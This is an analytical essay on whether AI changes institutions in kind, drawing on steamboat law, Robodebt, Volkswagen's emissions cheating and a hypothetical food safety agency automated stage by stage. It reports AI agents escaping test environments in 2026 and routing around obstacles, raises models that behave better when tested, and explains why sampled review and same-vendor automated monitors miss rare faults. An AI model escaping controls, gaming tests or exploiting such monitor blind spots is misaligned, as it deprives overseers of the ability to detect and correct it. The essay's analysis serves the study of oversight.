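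Governments acted faster on AI than they had on steamboats, but AI also changed faster. To correct a law, legislators need evidence that it has failed. Congress had ten years of inspections and prosecutions to examine before it replaced the steamboat law, and the boats of 1848 still worked much like those of 1838, so the evidence was still relevant. If an AI regulator collected evidence for ten years, much of it would be about models that were no longer in use.

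Makrehchi proposes that AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies if law, schools and labour markets adapt within years, but probably breaks the pattern if it overwhelms them within months. So far European law has adapted within years, although in November 2026 officials in Brussels still did not know how many AI incidents had happened.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments have more time than the pace of new models suggests. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing products and from diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. They expect diffusion to take decades. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work to suit the motors. Hospitals and tax offices have similar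 reasons to move slowly, and the law often requires them to.

Poor reliability is one obstacle to diffusion. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes later work in which Kapoor, Narayanan and co-authors recommend measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Suppose two programs each get 80 per cent of benefit claims right. The first always fails on claims from self-employed people, who make up a fifth of the total, so the office can send those claims to a clerk. The second fails at random, and its chance of getting ten claims in a row right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Only the first program is much use to the office, because its failures are predictable.

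In their guide to the essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their view surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, since a single release is weak evidence of a technology's course. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

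The objection is logically sound, though it does not show that AI is discontinuous either. A more practical problem with relying on slow diffusion is that AI companies use their own models as soon as they have them. The rise in Anthropic's figure took six months. The slow-diffusion argument works much better for a housing department than for the companies that most need oversight. According to a review in Jotwell, it also leaves room for laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

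### Tools that share the fault

Overseers have often relied on the people and machines they were overseeing. The Interstate Commerce Commission built its accounting rules from the railroads' own categories, and British courts accepted figures from the Post Office's faulty Horizon software as evidence of losses that had not occurred.

In both cases, a determined investigator had another way to check. An auditor could follow a delivery of cash through the bank's records. People can likewise check AI by reading a random sample of what it did, but a sample finds only common faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases include at least one is

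1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault appears in one transcript in 100, reviewers who read a random sample of 400 have a 98 per cent chance of finding it at least once. If it appears in one in a million, the same sample gives them a 0.04 per cent chance. To reach 95 per cent, they would have to read about three million transcripts, which at ten minutes each would take one person working full time roughly 300 years. Yet a company whose agents produce 50 million transcripts a week would have about fifty with the rarer fault.

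Automated reviewers can read everything, but they may share the faults of the models they review. A reviewer from a different developer helps, though perhaps less if both companies trained on much the same text. Kulveit and colleagues expect the problem to reach governments too, where people reviewing AI decisions may depend on more AI.

Nuclear inspectors supplement their plutonium accounting with seals and cameras, which can also fail, but not because of errors in measuring the plutonium. The nearest equivalents for AI agents are access logs and barriers on network connections, because these record or block what an agent does without interpreting it. Companies can keep such controls if they choose to. The premise that overseers had separate tools therefore describes good practice, which overseers have not always followed and which AI makes harder to maintain.

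### Machines that exceed their instructions

Failures sometimes made boilers and reactors behave in ways their owners did not want, whereas the AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 found ways around obstacles.

Some older software had spread out of control. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers much faster than he intended and disabled thousands of them. Morris had misjudged the result, but the program followed its code exactly, whereas the agents of 2026 worked out their own route.

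People have exceeded their instructions for much longer, as Sir Rutherford Alcock did when he organised the naval attack in Japan. Governments have centuries of experience with such officials. They choose people they trust, write instructions, demand reports, and recall or punish anyone who goes too far. AI agents may therefore be more like envoys than boilers.

The comparison is useful because some of these methods also work for AI, and one works better. A developer can put a model through a hundred simulated crises before deploying it, which no foreign secretary could do with an envoy. Other methods transfer badly. A developer can retrain a model or switch it off, but nobody knows whether that prospect restrains a model as the prospect of disgrace restrains an official. Many copies of a model can also act at once, and much faster than Alcock, who needed weeks to assemble his ships.

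Carmakers exposed the limits of testing before AI developers did. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. Researchers discovered the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on the road. Engineers had designed the software to do this, so prosecutors could find the people responsible and their emails. If an AI model learned to behave better during tests without anyone intending it, investigators would find no plan to cheat.

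This premise gives the strongest reason to think AI differs in kind. Institutions developed methods for handling machines, which might break, and people, who might disobey but could be questioned and punished. Neither set of methods suits an agent that can plan around its limits and may be indifferent to punishment. The incidents so far show that such behaviour can happen, but not how often it would happen in an ordinary government office, where an agent has narrower tasks and fewer tools.

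### A "death sentence" for institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, argue that AI damages institutions even when it does exactly what its designers intended. Their argument does not depend on anyone misusing AI (Hendrix 2026, *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*). They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They reason from affordances, the features of an object that invite some uses and discourage others, as a mug invites people to lift it to their mouths.

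Hartzog and Silbey describe three kinds of damage. AI erodes expertise, because staff lose their skills when it is right and spend time fixing its mistakes when it is wrong. It cuts decision-making short by hiding moral choices inside software, so that people no longer argue about the rules and revise them. And it isolates people from colleagues they would otherwise have had to disagree and cooperate with. Petrov is one of their examples of the courage that institutions lose when they replace people with software. As evidence of isolation, they cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that made more work for them. Of these, 42 per cent came to see the colleague who sent it as less trustworthy, which is harmful but far short of destroying an institution.

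Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In the abstract that appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he says he thinks they compare AI with courts and universities as they ought to work, when the fair comparison is with how they work now. For example, a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all.

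The history of automation supports Perlman on this point, since Dutch officials were often unfair when they awarded student grants by hand. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who receives a bill for $100,000 from a system that nobody can explain and everyone assumes to be correct. Something close to this happened in Australia under Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic. Their imagined case would be worse because nobody could explain the bill, whereas a lawyer who learned of Robodebt's averaging could explain exactly why the debt was wrong.

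Two of their claims about AI's limits already look too strong. They write that AI systems rarely produce truly original ideas, but in 2026 AI agents outdid experienced researchers at correcting faulty models, though the comparison favoured the agents. They also write that AI systems cannot choose to defy established norms. The escapes of 2026 suggest that AI can at least break rules, though nothing about them resembled Petrov's courage.

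Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point. As he reads them, Perlman wants to weigh costs against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey see a danger so great and so hard to reverse that it justifies precaution. Horwitz adds that respect for hierarchy and institutional roles was collapsing before AI, though AI may speed up the decline.

If Horwitz is right, AI's effect on these institutions is again one of degree. The opposing claim is itself limited to the current design of AI. In the podcast *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the case for tools built for one institution instead of general-purpose systems. If a court could use such a tool safely, the damage would come from particular designs and from how people introduce them.

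### An agency replaced one group at a time

A hypothetical food safety agency has 600 clerks, 300 inspectors, 95 lawyers and five commissioners. It decides 200,000 cases a year about whether kitchens may open or must close. The government replaces the agency's staff, one group at a time, with software from a single supplier and leaves the law unchanged.

Software replaces the clerks first, reading applications and issuing routine licences. Dutch officials who handled student grants went through much the same change, so this one is not different in kind.

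Next, cameras and temperature sensors replace the inspectors, and a model interprets the readings. Speed cameras are a fair precedent. The agency may learn more because sensors run all night, but nobody on its staff enters a kitchen any longer. Facts from outside the system can still reach the agency through appeals. An owner whose restaurant was closed because of a faulty sensor can bring a thermometer and a witness to one of the lawyers, who can tell the commissioners that the closure was unlawful.

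Then software replaces the lawyers, and the same supplier's model handles the appeals. It compares the owner's evidence with the sensor readings and usually gives the readings more weight. The five commissioners keep every power they had. If each reads ten files a day for 220 days, they will read 11,000 files in all, or 5.5 per cent of the total. But software wrote every file, so even a sample this large gives them no independent evidence. They can no longer discover a fault that the software misses unless they visit a kitchen themselves.

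This is probably the step that makes the agency a different kind of institution, even though its most senior people are still in office. Earlier agencies could conceal errors and ignore warnings, but someone inside or outside them could usually bring in facts from another source and force an official to respond. Now the agency gets its facts through the same supplier's software at every stage. The supplier can also change how the whole agency behaves with one update, whereas a new head of inspections would have had to persuade 300 people.

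Replacing the commissioners last would change fewer decisions than one might expect, because they already depended on the files. But it would remove the people whom a legislature can question and a president can dismiss.

The order of replacement matters, because if the government had replaced the commissioners first and kept everyone else, 995 people could still have noticed a bad decision, refused to carry it out or told a newspaper. A restaurant owner can also go to court. A court with human judges and its own experts could restore the missing check, though this would be harder if the judges relied on the same supplier's model to summarise the evidence.

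Human staff make a check possible but do not guarantee that anyone uses it. Robodebt had clerks, lawyers and ministers throughout, and the 2014 warning still did not stop it. An agency that kept 20 inspectors, sent them to randomly chosen kitchens and let them overrule the software might well have better oversight than one with 300 inspectors whose reports nobody read.

### What a handful of cases can prove

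The claim that earlier hazards left institutions intact is universal, so one clear counterexample refutes it. The steamboat board of 1852 is enough if it was a real transformation, and further examples only make the point harder to dismiss.

A few cases are weak evidence of how often something happens. Suppose researchers drew six technologies at random and found that all six had transformed the institutions that governed them. If only 61 per cent of all technologies had done so, the researchers would still get this result about one time in twenty, since 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05. The result is therefore consistent with nearly two in five technologies not having transformed their governing institutions.

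Historians have paid close attention to steamboats, railroads, the telegraph, radio, nuclear weapons and computers partly because these technologies changed governments, so they are not a random sample. A study of bicycles, sewing machines and refrigerators might find that existing officials mostly handled them. The six cases are also not independent. Congress modelled its radio commission on earlier ones, and the Atomic Energy Commission had the same grounds for removing members as the railroad commission. Several apparent confirmations may therefore reflect a single American habit of setting up commissions.

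Analogies can be useful even when the resemblance is not close. Hatz found that researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons also borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn which policies to avoid, and use bold proposals from the past to widen the range of options people will consider. Differences between the technologies can also be instructive. Software is hard to inspect, for example, so some researchers have proposed controls on the chips that AI needs, which are physical and come from few suppliers. Hatz also notes that as AI has developed, researchers have moved from the early history of the bomb to later treaties and regulators. The most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

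Historical evidence is least useful for deciding whether AI removes a check that no earlier technology removed, because such a change would have no precedent. Observing an agency that already uses AI would provide better evidence. Researchers could plant known errors among the agency's cases, as companies can to test their own monitors, and record whether anyone on the staff finds them without the software's help and has the power to stop the decision.
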